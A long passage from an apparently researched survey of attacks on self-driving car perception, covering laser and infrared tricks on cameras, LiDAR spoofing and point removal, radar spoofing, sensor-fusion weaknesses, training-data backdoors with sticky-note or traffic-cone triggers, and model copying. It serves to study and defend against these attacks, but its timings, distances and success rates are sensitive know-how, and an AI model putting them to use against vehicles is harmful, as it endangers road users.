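A phantom appears in the scene, where a person could see it, but an attacker can also shine light straight into the camera lens. *GhostImage* (2020) describes an attack that uses a projector to create ghosts, faint extra shapes caused by reflections inside the lens, so that the camera records a pattern that isn't on the road. The attack requires accurate aim and a lens that produces strong enough ghosts, and the researchers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the sensor and the neural network.

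Another group of attacks exploits the rolling shutter found in most car cameras. A rolling shutter exposes the image one row of pixels after another. If a light flashes while only some rows are collecting light, only those rows record it, and a coloured stripe appears across the image. People see a fast enough flicker as steady light, so they notice nothing unusual.

Suppose a camera exposes 1,000 rows one after another over a thirtieth of a second, so each row starts about 0.033 milliseconds after the one above it. If every row collects light for 1 millisecond, a very short flash reaches the 30 or so rows that are open at that moment. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the flash reaches about 300 rows, but it is harder to see because each row has also collected ten times as much ordinary light. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles et al., 2021) accordingly lists long exposures as a limit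 on these attacks. It also notes that the method can only produce translucent stripes in a limited range of colours, whereas a sticker can carry almost any pattern.

Timing the flashes is even harder. If they come 0.1 per cent too slowly for this camera, the stripe moves by one row per image, or 30 rows per second. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack that lights a traffic sign with a flickering lamp. The recognition result keeps changing as the stripes roll across the sign, so an attacker who wants a stable error has to match the flicker to the shutter.

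### Turning a red light green

A stripe can change the apparent colour of a traffic light if it covers the lit lamp. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, shone a pulsed laser into the camera to lay a green stripe over a red light or a red stripe over a green one. Many laser settings can work, but a stripe that is too wide can stop the software from finding the traffic light at all, and a laser that is too strong blinds the whole sensor. The researchers tested two open-source recognition systems, one from Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu.

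| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes on street images, Apollo | 18.2% | 34.4% |
| Real laser, five stationary cameras, both systems | 20.5% | 45.0% |
| Real laser, most vulnerable stationary camera, both systems | 30% | 86.3% |
| Roadside attacker 40 to 80 m from a moving car, Apollo | 42.1% (16 of 38) | 18% (9 of 50) |

The most vulnerable camera was an evaluation board with an image sensor that the researchers believe Tesla uses, but the test did not involve a Tesla car or Tesla's software. Many of the other stationary attacks made the system miss the traffic light, which happened in 35 per cent of attacks on red lights and 27 per cent of attacks on green lights. A well-designed car should then slow down or stop, and it can check its map for a light that the camera missed.

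In the first moving tests, the laser travelled inside the car, so the researchers did not have to aim from a distance. The attack fooled Apollo over successive frames in 23 of 27 trials, for more than a second in the best cases. In the more realistic test in the table's last row, a researcher at the roadside aimed the laser by hand at a camera on the windscreen of a car moving at up to 20 km/h. The beam stayed on the lens in 77 of 88 trials (87.5 per cent, although the paper prints 89.8). Only 25 of the 88 trials changed the recognised colour, which Yan and colleagues blame on unsteady aim. Red-to-green attacks succeeded more often in this test, the reverse of the stationary results, so the rates from either test may not hold elsewhere.

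The attacker cannot see where the stripe falls in the image and needs to know the camera's frame rate to keep it steady, though Yan and colleagues point out that a slowly drifting stripe may still cover the lamp for a few seconds. They found no production self-driving car to test, so they replayed their best results to Apollo in a driving simulator. The simulated car reacted to the false colour in less than half a second, and in some runs it drove through a red light into traffic or stopped in the middle of the junction. These runs show what a successful attack could cause, but they do not measure how often an attack would succeed.

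An attacker can illuminate the object instead of the camera. *Fool the Stoplight* mentions an attack in which Bhupathiraju and colleagues pointed a laser at the traffic light. Reflectors inside the housing scatter the beam, so the attacker doesn't have to hit a small lens on a moving car.

### Infrared light on traffic signs

People cannot see infrared light, but image sensors respond to some of it, so most cameras have a filter that blocks it. Some car cameras lack this filter so that they work better in the dark. Infrared light shows up in their images as a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange.

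Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, aimed an infrared laser at traffic signs. The camera recorded a coloured spot on the sign that a driver would not have seen. Software chose the spot's size, position and brightness by testing variations on a recognition model and comparing its confidence scores, so the attacker needs a model similar to the one in the car. Any wrong label counted as a success.

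In stationary tests, the attack always worked with the laser up to 25 metres from the sign and never from farther away. In the outdoor driving tests, the laser was much closer, 3 metres from the sign at night and 1.5 metres by day. The car approached from 12 metres away at up to 13 km/h, and the classifiers misread at least 80 per cent of the frames in every test with the main camera. These tests don't show that the attack works against a moving car with the laser 25 metres from the sign.

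A projected spot's effect depends on the sign, the lighting and the type of model. A purple spot stands out less on a red stop sign than on a white speed limit sign. Indoors, a spot designed for dim light lost much of its effect on the stop sign once the lighting exceeded 230 lux. The daytime driving tests used newly designed spots at about 980 lux, still far darker than direct sunlight. YOLOv3, a single-pass detector, misread the stop sign from 6 metres, the distance the researchers had designed the spot for, but not from 4, 5 or 7 metres.

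These infrared attacks don't work if the camera has an infrared filter. Manufacturers seldom say whether their cameras have one, though the researchers believe that the Tesla Model 3's cameras do not. They tested automotive camera sensors with research models, not a production car's own sign recognition. Later work includes *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), on attacks meant to produce a specific wrong label, and *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), on traffic sign classification.

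### Sound and image stabilisation

Some cameras use motion sensors to correct for vibration. Sound at the right frequency can shake the tiny moving parts in these sensors, making them report movement when the camera is still. The camera's correction then blurs the image. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) models a more direct effect, in which sound shakes the stabiliser and moves the image sensor during the exposure. The paper simulates the resulting blur to attack object trackers. A later section covers simulated sound attacks on end-to-end driving models.

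Ji and colleagues used sound in *Poltergeist* (2021) to produce blurred images that deceived object detectors, according to Yan and colleagues. But the sound affects the whole image, and an attacker has little control over the detector's incorrect output.

*TPatch* (2024) combines sound with an adversarial patch. The patch has no effect on the detector until the right kind of blur appears, so the attacker can leave it by the road and choose when to activate it. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to produce the intended blur because sound has only a limited effect on the sensor, so they designed the patch around blurs that are easier to cause. They also had to prevent strong vibration during normal driving from triggering it by accident. A camera without this kind of image stabilisation would not react to the sound.

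### Presence, timing and traces

Phantoms can also be printed instead of projected or shown on a screen. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who breaks into a printing company's network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it is printed. The attacker does not have to visit the road, but the altered poster stays there as evidence.

| Attack | On site | Has to follow the car | Timing | Trace at the scene |
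|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected phantom | Projector, possibly on a drone | No, if projected onto a fixed surface | While the car is in view | None after the projection ends |
| Phantom on a hacked billboard | Nobody | No | While a car is in view | No physical trace |
| Phantom in a printed advertisement | Nobody | No | Any time | The advertisement |
| Flickering lamp on a sign | Lamp | No | Flicker matched to the shutter | None after removal of the lamp |
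| Laser into the lens | Attacker and laser | Yes | Pulses matched to the shutter, with the stripe over the traffic light | None after removal of the laser |
| Infrared laser on a sign | Laser | No | Any time | None after removal of the laser |
| Sound with a patch | Sound source and patch | Has to reach the car with sound | While the camera sees the patch | The patch |

Shining a laser into the lens is the most demanding of these attacks, because the attacker has to be on site, keep the laser aimed at a moving car and get the timing right. Many LiDAR spoofing attacks, covered in the next section, have the same aiming problem. Showing a phantom on a hacked billboard requires much less work at the roadside, but the attacker first has to break into the billboard, a step the researchers skipped by using their own television.

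Nassi and colleagues list the lack of evidence at the scene as one of the main dangers of phantoms. A phantom leaves nothing on the road, but if it appeared on a hacked billboard, the operator may still have the altered video or a record of the break-in. The car's camera must also have captured whatever caused the error. An attack that uses infrared light or a rolling-shutter stripe may be visible only in the camera image, so an investigation could depend on whether the car saved those few frames.

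## False and missing objects in LiDAR, radar and combined sensors

LiDAR can show that a pedestrian projected onto the road is only a flat image, but it measures with pulses of light, so an attacker can interfere by sending other pulses.

### From delay to distance

A LiDAR sensor fires a short infrared pulse in a known direction and times how long the reflection takes to return. The distance to the reflecting surface is

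d = c · t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, and t is the delay. The division by two is there because the light travels to the surface and back. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds produces a point 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 40 nanoseconds and the sensor accepts it instead, the point appears 6 metres away in the same direction. The timing has to be very precise, since an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

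*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes two earlier attacks. Petit and colleagues relayed a sensor's own pulses back to it from another position. The false points always appeared farther away than the attacker's device, because each pulse had to reach the device before it could be relayed. Shin and colleagues later placed points closer than the device. Early rotating LiDARs fire in a fixed sequence, so a device that detects one pulse can predict when the next ones are due and send its false reflections early.

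### Sixty points that became a car

False points are of little use to an attacker unless the perception software groups them into an object. Cao and colleagues tested this on Baidu's Apollo platform. They attacked a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating sensor with 16 laser beams, and could inject about 100 points, about 60 of them stable. They then added these points to LiDAR recordings of Californian streets and ran Apollo's detector on the modified recordings.

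The researchers first replayed earlier attacks, tried 100 different angles and generated 100 random shapes, but none of these made the detector report an object. One likely reason is that a real car just ahead can produce as many as a thousand points over a much wider angle than each attack covered.

The attack worked once Cao and colleagues designed it around the neural network. Apollo sorts the points into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, viewed from above, and summarises each cell with a few statistics, such as the point count and average height. The network then gives each cell a probability of belonging to an obstacle and a confidence score. The researchers looked for the rotation, distance and height of the fake points that would raise both values at a chosen spot in front of the car. The usual gradient-based search often got stuck, so they started it from many positions. With 60 fake points,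 about 75 per cent of attempts produced an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead.

The software loses much of the height information when it flattens the point cloud into a grid, so the detector can mistake reflections from the road surface for part of an obstacle. In one case, this helped the attacker turn 20 injected points into an obstacle with 283 points.

In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made the software plan a stop from 43 km/h within one second. The simulator has no vehicle physics, and few cars can brake that hard, so the result shows the software's plan rather than how a real car would have moved. In another run, a car waiting at a red light remained stopped after the light turned green because the false obstacle was too close to drive around.

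The researchers knew the model's internals, recorded the laser attack indoors and never aimed it at a moving car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) removed the need to know the model's internals. Its attack used up to 200 points to imitate distant or partly hidden cars, which produce only a few points in real LiDAR data. Detectors have to recognize real cars from so few points, and they also detected the fake ones directly in front of the vehicle.

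### Making a pedestrian disappear

A false obstacle usually makes a car brake, while a missing one can make it hit someone. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes how to delete genuine points by exploiting two ordinary features of LiDAR systems. By default, the sensor keeps only the strongest reflection of each pulse. The sensor and the driving software also discard very close points, usually those within a metre, because these tend to be stray reflections from the sensor's housing or the car's roof.

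The attacker sends a strong pulse timed to look like a reflection from inside this discarded zone. The sensor keeps this pulse and ignores the weaker, genuine reflection. A filter then deletes the false point, leaving no point in that direction. Kim and Kaur (2024) note in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that a LiDAR treats a missing reflection as the absence of an object.

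Unlike the 2019 injection attack, this one doesn't require a carefully optimised pattern or any knowledge of the neural network. The false points only have to be close enough for the filter to delete them. Indoors, the researchers could remove every point across 45 degrees of a VLP-16's view. At distance d, an attack over an angle Δθ hides a strip of width

w = 2d · sin(Δθ/2).

At a distance of 10 metres, an attack that removes LiDAR points across an 8-degree angle hides a strip 1.4 metres wide, and one that covers 45 degrees hides 7.7 metres. In street recordings with targets 6 to 28 metres away, 8 degrees was enough to remove all of a pedestrian's points, and 24 degrees all of a car's. Detectors failed at smaller angles than these, and Apollo stopped detecting pedestrians at 3 degrees and cars at 15.

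The researchers also tried the attack outdoors. With the sensor on the roof of a stationary vehicle, the attack removed all the points from a person walking past 4 metres ahead once they entered the attacked region. The researchers then drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone while a tracking system aimed the laser at the car's sensor. The attack removed at least 90 per cent of the cone's points with a success rate of 92.7 per cent, and all of them with a success rate of 83.6 per cent. This showed that a laser can follow a slowly moving sensor. However, the attack was weaker in daylight and at longer distances, and the researchers tested it only up to 10 metres, which a car in traffic covers in about a second.

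### Random timing and fingerprinted pulses

Both of these attacks depended on a sensor that fires at predictable times. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, checked how much of the earlier work held for other sensors. They tested nine LiDARs, together with three types of object detector trained on five datasets. Many newer LiDARs have one of two features that make spoofing harder:

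- Timing randomisation varies the moment at which the sensor fires. An attacker can no longer predict the next pulse, so a false reflection appears at an unpredictable distance.
- Pulse fingerprinting marks the sensor's own light. Some sensors send pulses in pairs, vary the gap within each pair and accept only reflections with the matching gap.

Manufacturers introduced both to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, not to stop attackers. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine sensors, and five of the six newer ones randomise their timing.

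Sato and colleagues used an improved device to inject more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, compared with about 200 in earlier work. This was enough to draw a recognisable car or person, so the attacker no longer had to exploit a weakness in the detector. However, the VLP-16 was the only one of the nine sensors on which they could place a chosen pattern. Earlier injection studies had all assumed that an attacker could do this, so their success rates apply to one sensor design from 2016.

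Removal by precisely timed pulses also failed on the newer sensors, but another method, high-frequency removal, doesn't require the attacker to predict the sensor's timing. It sends pulses at a much higher rate than the sensor's own. Nearly every measurement then picks up false pulses that drown out the genuine reflection, and the points scatter to random distances. The attack removed more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars.

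IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* summarised the results as showing that newer LiDARs deter false objects but not the removal of real ones. That summary is fair for timing randomisation, but fingerprinting also blocked most of the high-frequency removal attack. Some false pulses still got through because, when pulses arrive densely enough, two will sometimes have the right gap by chance.

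### At 60 km/h and from 110 metres

Until 2025, no published attack had worked on a LiDAR moving faster than 5 km/h or from more than 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to exceed both limits in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). Earlier aiming systems looked for the sensor in an ordinary camera image, which worked at 5 metres but not at 10 in the researchers' test. The researchers instead used an infrared camera, which picks up the LiDAR's own light from 100 metres or more.

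They also adapted high-frequency removal to sensors with fingerprinting, by concentrating the pulses on the moments when the sensor scans the target. In stationary tests, this removed 100 per cent of the points in the attacked area on the Hesai AT128 and 96 per cent on the Hesai XT32. The older version never removed more than about 20 per cent.

For the high-speed tests, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. A roadside device began the attack when the car was about 110 metres away. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian during the attack at 60 km/h and how often it did so without an attack.

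| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attack | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

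The attack worked on the Livox Horizon even though the sensor randomises its timing. The researchers estimated that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. If the system takes half a second to react, the car travels another 8 metres before braking, so it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who reappears 20 metres ahead.

The results for the AT128, which has fingerprinting, are harder to interpret. The attack had a large effect beyond 50 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian half the time with or without the attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at close range to their device sometimes failing to receive the LiDAR's light. They may be right, but because the detector missed so often without an attack, the close-range results are a poor measure of both the attack and the protection from fingerprinting.

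A separate experiment used a self-driving vehicle running the open-source software Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under a high-frequency removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In another test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. The vehicle's first-generation Velodyne sensor had neither of the protective features.

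The 60 km/h result and the crash therefore come from different vehicles with different sensors. The researchers consider it very likely that a self-driving car would also crash at high speed, but their test site was unsuitable for testing this. The roadside device needs a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. Before publication, the researchers informed companies that use LiDAR in level 3 and level 4 vehicles. They acknowledge that robotaxi operators such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures.

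Sato and colleagues urge manufacturers to strengthen randomisation and fingerprinting, but a more complex fingerprint needs more pulses per measurement. Doubling the number of pulses would double the laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and spreading the same power over more pulses would shorten the sensor's range.

A car could detect that somebody is flooding its LiDAR, because the scattered points look unlike any normal scene. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*, extended the work to detection. Detecting the attack lets the car slow down, but doesn't recover a pedestrian hidden by the attack. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the remaining point cloud is close to random noise and has no structure from which software could recover the scene. The paper proposes reconstructing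 the scene from the full light signal that the sensor received.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) gets around the optical protections by using electromagnetic interference instead of laser light to disturb a LiDAR's receiver, monitoring sensors or beam steering. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) inject points that mislead a vehicle about its own position. Vehicles can locate themselves by matching successive LiDAR scans, and this attack succeeded even in cities, where buildings and other features normally keep the matching stable. As a defense, they propose comparing the result with data from the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser can't influence.

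### Objects with misleading shapes

An attacker can also mislead a LiDAR with a solid object. The calculation resembles the one for stickers, but a search program adjusts the object's surface instead of colours until the resulting points lower the detector's confidence. The shape doesn't alter the direction of each outgoing laser beam, only how far the beam travels before it is reflected.

The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an adversarial object that researchers placed on the roof of a vehicle. It hid the whole vehicle from LiDAR detection with a success rate of 80 per cent. The vehicle still reflected light as before, but the object caused the network that interprets the LiDAR points to miss the vehicle.

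Cao and colleagues argue in *You Can't See Me* that such objects must be manufactured extremely accurately, but the attacker does not have to aim or synchronise anything. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting offer no protection, because the sensor receives genuine reflections of its own pulses. A shaped object therefore threatens new LiDARs as well as old ones, provided it also works on the car's detector.

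### False distances in radar

Most car radars send a continuous radio signal whose frequency rises steadily, then starts again. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal has risen to a higher frequency, and the radar calculates the distance from the difference between the two. If the frequency rises by 20 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from an object 30 metres away returns after 0.2 microseconds, so the difference is 4 megahertz. If an attacker's signal produces a difference of 2 megahertz, the radar reports an object at 15 metres.

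A false signal has to follow the radar's own sweep closely, or the radar will register it as noise. It also has to produce a believable speed reading. Radar measures speed from small shifts between successive sweeps, and a tracker may reject an object whose measured speed doesn't match its change in position.

Miura and colleagues published a low-cost distance-spoofing attack on this type of radar in 2019. Sato and colleagues cite it as one reason not to treat radar as a safe backup for LiDAR. There is still much less evidence on radar attacks than on LiDAR attacks, and it doesn't show that an attacker could fool a moving car's radar, LiDAR and cameras at the same time.

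### When one sensor is enough

According to Guesmi and Shafique, designers who combine sensors assume that at least one will usually be reliable. A reliable sensor helps only if the system can identify it. The number of sensors an attacker has to fool depends on the rule for combining their outputs and on whether the goal is to hide an object or create a false one.

| Rule for accepting an object | To hide a real object | To invent an object |
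|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR must both report it | Deceive either one | Deceive both |
| A report from either one is enough | Deceive both | Deceive either one |
| Two of three sensors must report it | Deceive two | Deceive two |

The behaviour of the Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian was consistent with the second rule. The third rule is a compromise between the other two, but it only works for objects that all three sensors can recognise, so it can't be used to read signs and traffic lights.

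Cao and colleagues tested three camera-LiDAR fusion models in *You Can't See Me*. They took recordings of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, deleted the LiDAR points that their attack would have removed, and left the camera images unchanged. They then checked whether the models detected the targets.

| Fusion model | How it combines the sensors | Pedestrians found, before and after | Vehicles found, before and after |
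|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | The camera proposes regions, and LiDAR points inside them give the 3D box | 73% → 4% | 72% → 6% |
| AVOD | Merges camera and LiDAR features | 80% → 3% | 82% → 8% |
| Autoware | Compares separate detections, which must overlap by at least half | 63% → 0% | 44% → 0% |

An attack on LiDAR alone defeated all three models. Autoware's result follows from the first rule in the previous table, because without a LiDAR detection, the camera's detection had nothing to overlap with. The other two models have no such written rule, but both need LiDAR to locate objects in three dimensions.

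Part of the drop comes from how the researchers counted detections. A detection had to overlap closely with the object's true position, so a model that detected a car but placed it slightly wrong scored a miss. When they averaged over looser and stricter overlap thresholds, Frustum-ConvNet still found 29 per cent of the vehicles. A planner might well brake for a car detected in roughly the right place. For pedestrians the average was only 11 per cent, so the counting method doesn't account for the whole drop.

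Faking an object is harder when both the camera and the LiDAR must detect it, but a real car can supply the camera detection. The camera doesn't measure depth, so false LiDAR points along the same line of sight may match the car's outline while placing it at the wrong distance. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues attacked camera and LiDAR fusion by injecting points into the LiDAR alone, without knowing the model.

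An attacker who has to deceive both the camera and the LiDAR may need only one object. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues attacked both sensors with a physical object in the road. Changing an object's shape alters both its appearance in the camera image and its laser reflections, so a search can find a shape that lowers the confidence of both detectors. If, for example, attacks on the camera and on the LiDAR each work 60 per cent of the time and fail independently, both work in only 36 per cent of cases. With one shaped object, the successes may coincide, and the combined rate could be as high as 60 per cent. A laser aimed at the LiDAR and a projector aimed at the camera don't have this advantage, and the attacker has to keep both on target.

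Sato and colleagues argued in 2025 that sensor fusion is far from sufficient as a defence, because level 4 vehicles rely heavily on LiDAR and the team's attack had worked on real driving software. Their crash test only weakly supports this, because the Autoware vehicle detected obstacles with LiDAR alone. Their argument that extra LiDARs may not help is stronger. Manufacturers avoid pointing several LiDARs at the same area because of interference, so an attacker may need to disturb only the one that covers a pedestrian.

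## Poisoned training data, hidden triggers and copied models

An attacker using a sticker or a laser pulse has to fool a network whose training was not tampered with. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can build the error into the network beforehand, and may then need only something as simple as a sticky note to trigger it on the road.

### How a backdoor gets in

In the BSI's example, the training set includes pictures of stop signs that carry a yellow note and are falsely labelled as something else, such as "speed limit". Training lowers the loss over all the pictures, including the altered ones, so the network learns to classify an ordinary stop sign as "stop" and one with a yellow note as "speed limit".

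An ordinary test checks only the first rule. Suppose the developer tests the network on 10,000 pictures of signs without notes and it reads 9,500 correctly. Its accuracy is 95 per cent whether it would misread every sign with a note or none of them, and a bigger test set of the same kind would not change that. Even if one real sign in 100,000 carried such a note by chance, the test set would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, and misreading it would add one error to 500 ordinary ones.

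The example closely resembles an early experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a Faster R-CNN detector on a set of 8,612 pictures of American stop, speed limit and warning signs. They made a poisoned version of the set for each of three triggers, all about the size of a sticky note.

| Trigger in training | Average accuracy without trigger | Accuracy on speed limit signs without trigger | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limit |
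|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The network with the flower backdoor scored slightly higher on average than the clean one, but all three poisoned networks did worse on speed limit signs, by up to 12 percentage points. A tester comparing them with the clean network might have noticed this drop, but would still not have known that a trigger existed. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

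Retraining did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network for American signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The retrained network classified 74.9 per cent of the Swedish signs correctly without the trigger and 61.6 per cent with it. When they amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger and then retrained, the figures were 68.3 and 45.1 per cent. After retraining, the trigger made errors more common but no longer produced one chosen wrong label.

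Some poisoning has no trigger and makes the model worse in general use. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning 10 per cent of the data made a network misclassify one class 99 per cent of the time. They expect a developer to catch this, because the errors also occur on ordinary test pictures. But a developer may miss errors on rare objects. If only 20 of 10,000 test pictures show a wheelchair user, a model that misses all of them loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

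### Traffic cones and false lanes

An attacker has to train a lane detection network to predict a false lane curve, because the task has no classes to swap. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, in an arrangement they could not find in common driving datasets. They added the cones to some of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public motorway dataset, and redrew the labelled lane lines to lead into the next lane.

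With 20 poisoned images (0.6 per cent of the set), the cones shifted the detected direction of travel by an average of 16 to 25 degrees, depending on the network. With 100 poisoned images (2.8 per cent), the average shift was 21 to 25 degrees. Unpoisoned networks were off by only 1 to 3 degrees on the same pictures. Han and colleagues also report a success rate of about 96 per cent with less than 3 per cent of the data poisoned, but their detailed results give angles instead, measured on 50 test images with the cones.

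Han and colleagues then put real cones in front of two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo test vehicle and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The small vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and hit the roadside trees. The researchers describe such runs as examples and give no success rate.

Han's attack did less well in a later comparison on harder images. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10 per cent of the 88,000 training images in CULane, which include busy city streets. Han's attack succeeded 63 to 69 per cent of the time on four networks. Their own method, which uses an image generator to paint a natural-looking patch of mud or a cone where the network is most sensitive, succeeded 67 to 76 per cent of the time.

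These rates mostly measure how many points of the detected lane lines lie close to the attacker's false ones, so they cannot be compared with the 96 per cent. They also understate how well the attack worked. One of the networks placed 74 per cent of the points correctly on clean pictures and followed the false lanes in 76 per cent of cases, so it had learned the attacker's lanes about as well as the real ones. But 10 per cent of CULane is about 8,800 images, and Liao and colleagues assume the attacker has the original training data and knows which network the victim will use. With real cones on closed roads, the success rate was 57 per cent over 100 images.

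### Labels that match the picture

Somebody who compares pictures with their labels can spot a false one. In clean-label poisoning, the label is correct for what a reviewer sees.

Han and colleagues poisoned training data by exploiting image scaling. Cameras deliver large pictures, and software shrinks them before training. An attacker can alter a large picture almost invisibly so that the shrunken version shows something else. The reviewer sees a correctly labelled right-hand bend, while the network receives a left-hand bend with two cones, still labelled as a right-hand bend. The attack turned the detected direction by 21 to 35 degrees. The attacker must guess the scaling method correctly, but only a few are in common use. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer could recognise the fake in the shrunken pictures, so checking those seems an obvious precaution.

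A simpler attack works on LiDAR data. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) added a dense cluster of points to cars that were correctly labelled "car". The detector learned to treat the cluster as a feature of cars, so it could report a pedestrian or cyclist with the same cluster as a car. They poisoned 16 of 3,260 training frames (0.5 per cent) from KITTI, a public collection of street recordings. When pedestrians and cyclists had the cluster, the PointPillars detector then reported 63 per cent of the pedestrians and 83 per cent of the cyclists as cars, and failed to detect nearly all the others.

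As a control, Parsons and Li poisoned the data with a random cluster of the same size. The resulting detector also missed every pedestrian and cyclist who carried the cluster, and it reported 42 per cent of them as cars. Their optimised design therefore mainly affected whether a car appeared in the person's place. Both detectors were poisoned, so the comparison doesn't show how a clean detector would react to such a cluster.

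The poisoned detector also performed somewhat worse than the original when the trigger was absent. Its average precision, a combined score for finding and placing objects, was 6.1 points lower, and a developer might well ask why. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the additional training rather than the poison, because the control lost 7.7 points. But the control's training data also contained poison, so a detector retrained on clean data would have been a better comparison.

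On a second detector, the attack reached a 48 per cent success rate, but only with 10 per cent poisoned data and a looser definition of success. The rate fell to about 26 per cent when the researchers ignored detections with a confidence below 0.5. They inserted all the points digitally and do not establish whether a real object would work.

### Who can reach the data

| Access point | What an attacker there could change | What the carmaker can still check |
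|---|---|---|
| Public or purchased dataset | Pictures and labels | Whether the labels match the pictures |
| Outside labelling company | Labels, and pictures if it returns the files | The labels, and the returned files against the originals |
| Recordings from test vehicles or customers' cars | The scene in front of the sensors | Unusual objects, but the recording and label are both genuine |
| Pre-trained model | The model's parameters | The finished model |
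| Supplier of a complete perception system | Data, labels and training | The finished model, unless the supplier also hands over the data |

Researchers disagree about how easily attackers could tamper with training labels. Han and colleagues regard data vendors and labelling companies as an easy target for attackers, since developers commonly hire them. Parsons and Li consider false labels unrealistic because purchased labels go through review and companies that label their own data control the process tightly.

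Simple arithmetic supports Parsons and Li, provided that somebody does the review. A reviewer who checks a random 5 per cent of the images has about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one of Han's 20 false labels, and with 100 false labels the chance exceeds 99 per cent. The reviewer must also realise that the label is deliberate. Daniel Gille of the Cyberagentur, Germany's state-owned cybersecurity research agency, says in its *AI training under fire* (2026) that training data is often incomplete, poorly labelled or even manipulated, and in such data one more wrong label attracts little attention.

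Recordings from the road are harder to protect because an attacker can tamper with them without access to the manufacturer's computers. In Parsons and Li's scenario, the attacker places an object on cars where data-collection vehicles pass. If the manufacturer used recordings from customers' cars, ordinary roads would be exposed too. However, the attacker cannot choose which recordings the manufacturer keeps, and poisoning 0.5 per cent of a million frames would mean getting the object into 5,000 of them. Gupta and Passerone add that an attacker could intercept and alter the data on its way from the vehicle.

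Buyers of pre-trained models usually see neither the data nor the training. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and outside models it uses. Their report concludes a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) discusses the risk to models that label every pixel of a street scene, and *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) targets language-based driving models. Later sections cover the EU's risk scenario for suppliers and the BSI's guidance on data quality.

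### Copying the model

One way to copy a model f is to query it. The attacker submits many inputs xᵢ, records the outputs and trains a new model g to reproduce them:

min Σ D(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)).

D measures the difference between two outputs. The copy can have a different internal structure, and it will resemble the original most closely on the kinds of input the attacker submitted.

This suits online services, which respond quickly and often return confidence scores. A car owner could show pictures to the camera and read the recognised speed limit from the dashboard. At one picture every two seconds, 100,000 pictures would take a little over two days. That is feasible for a patient attacker, but each picture yields only a label, and the copy would cover only what the dashboard displays. The car shows its estimate of a pedestrian's position in less detail, if at all.

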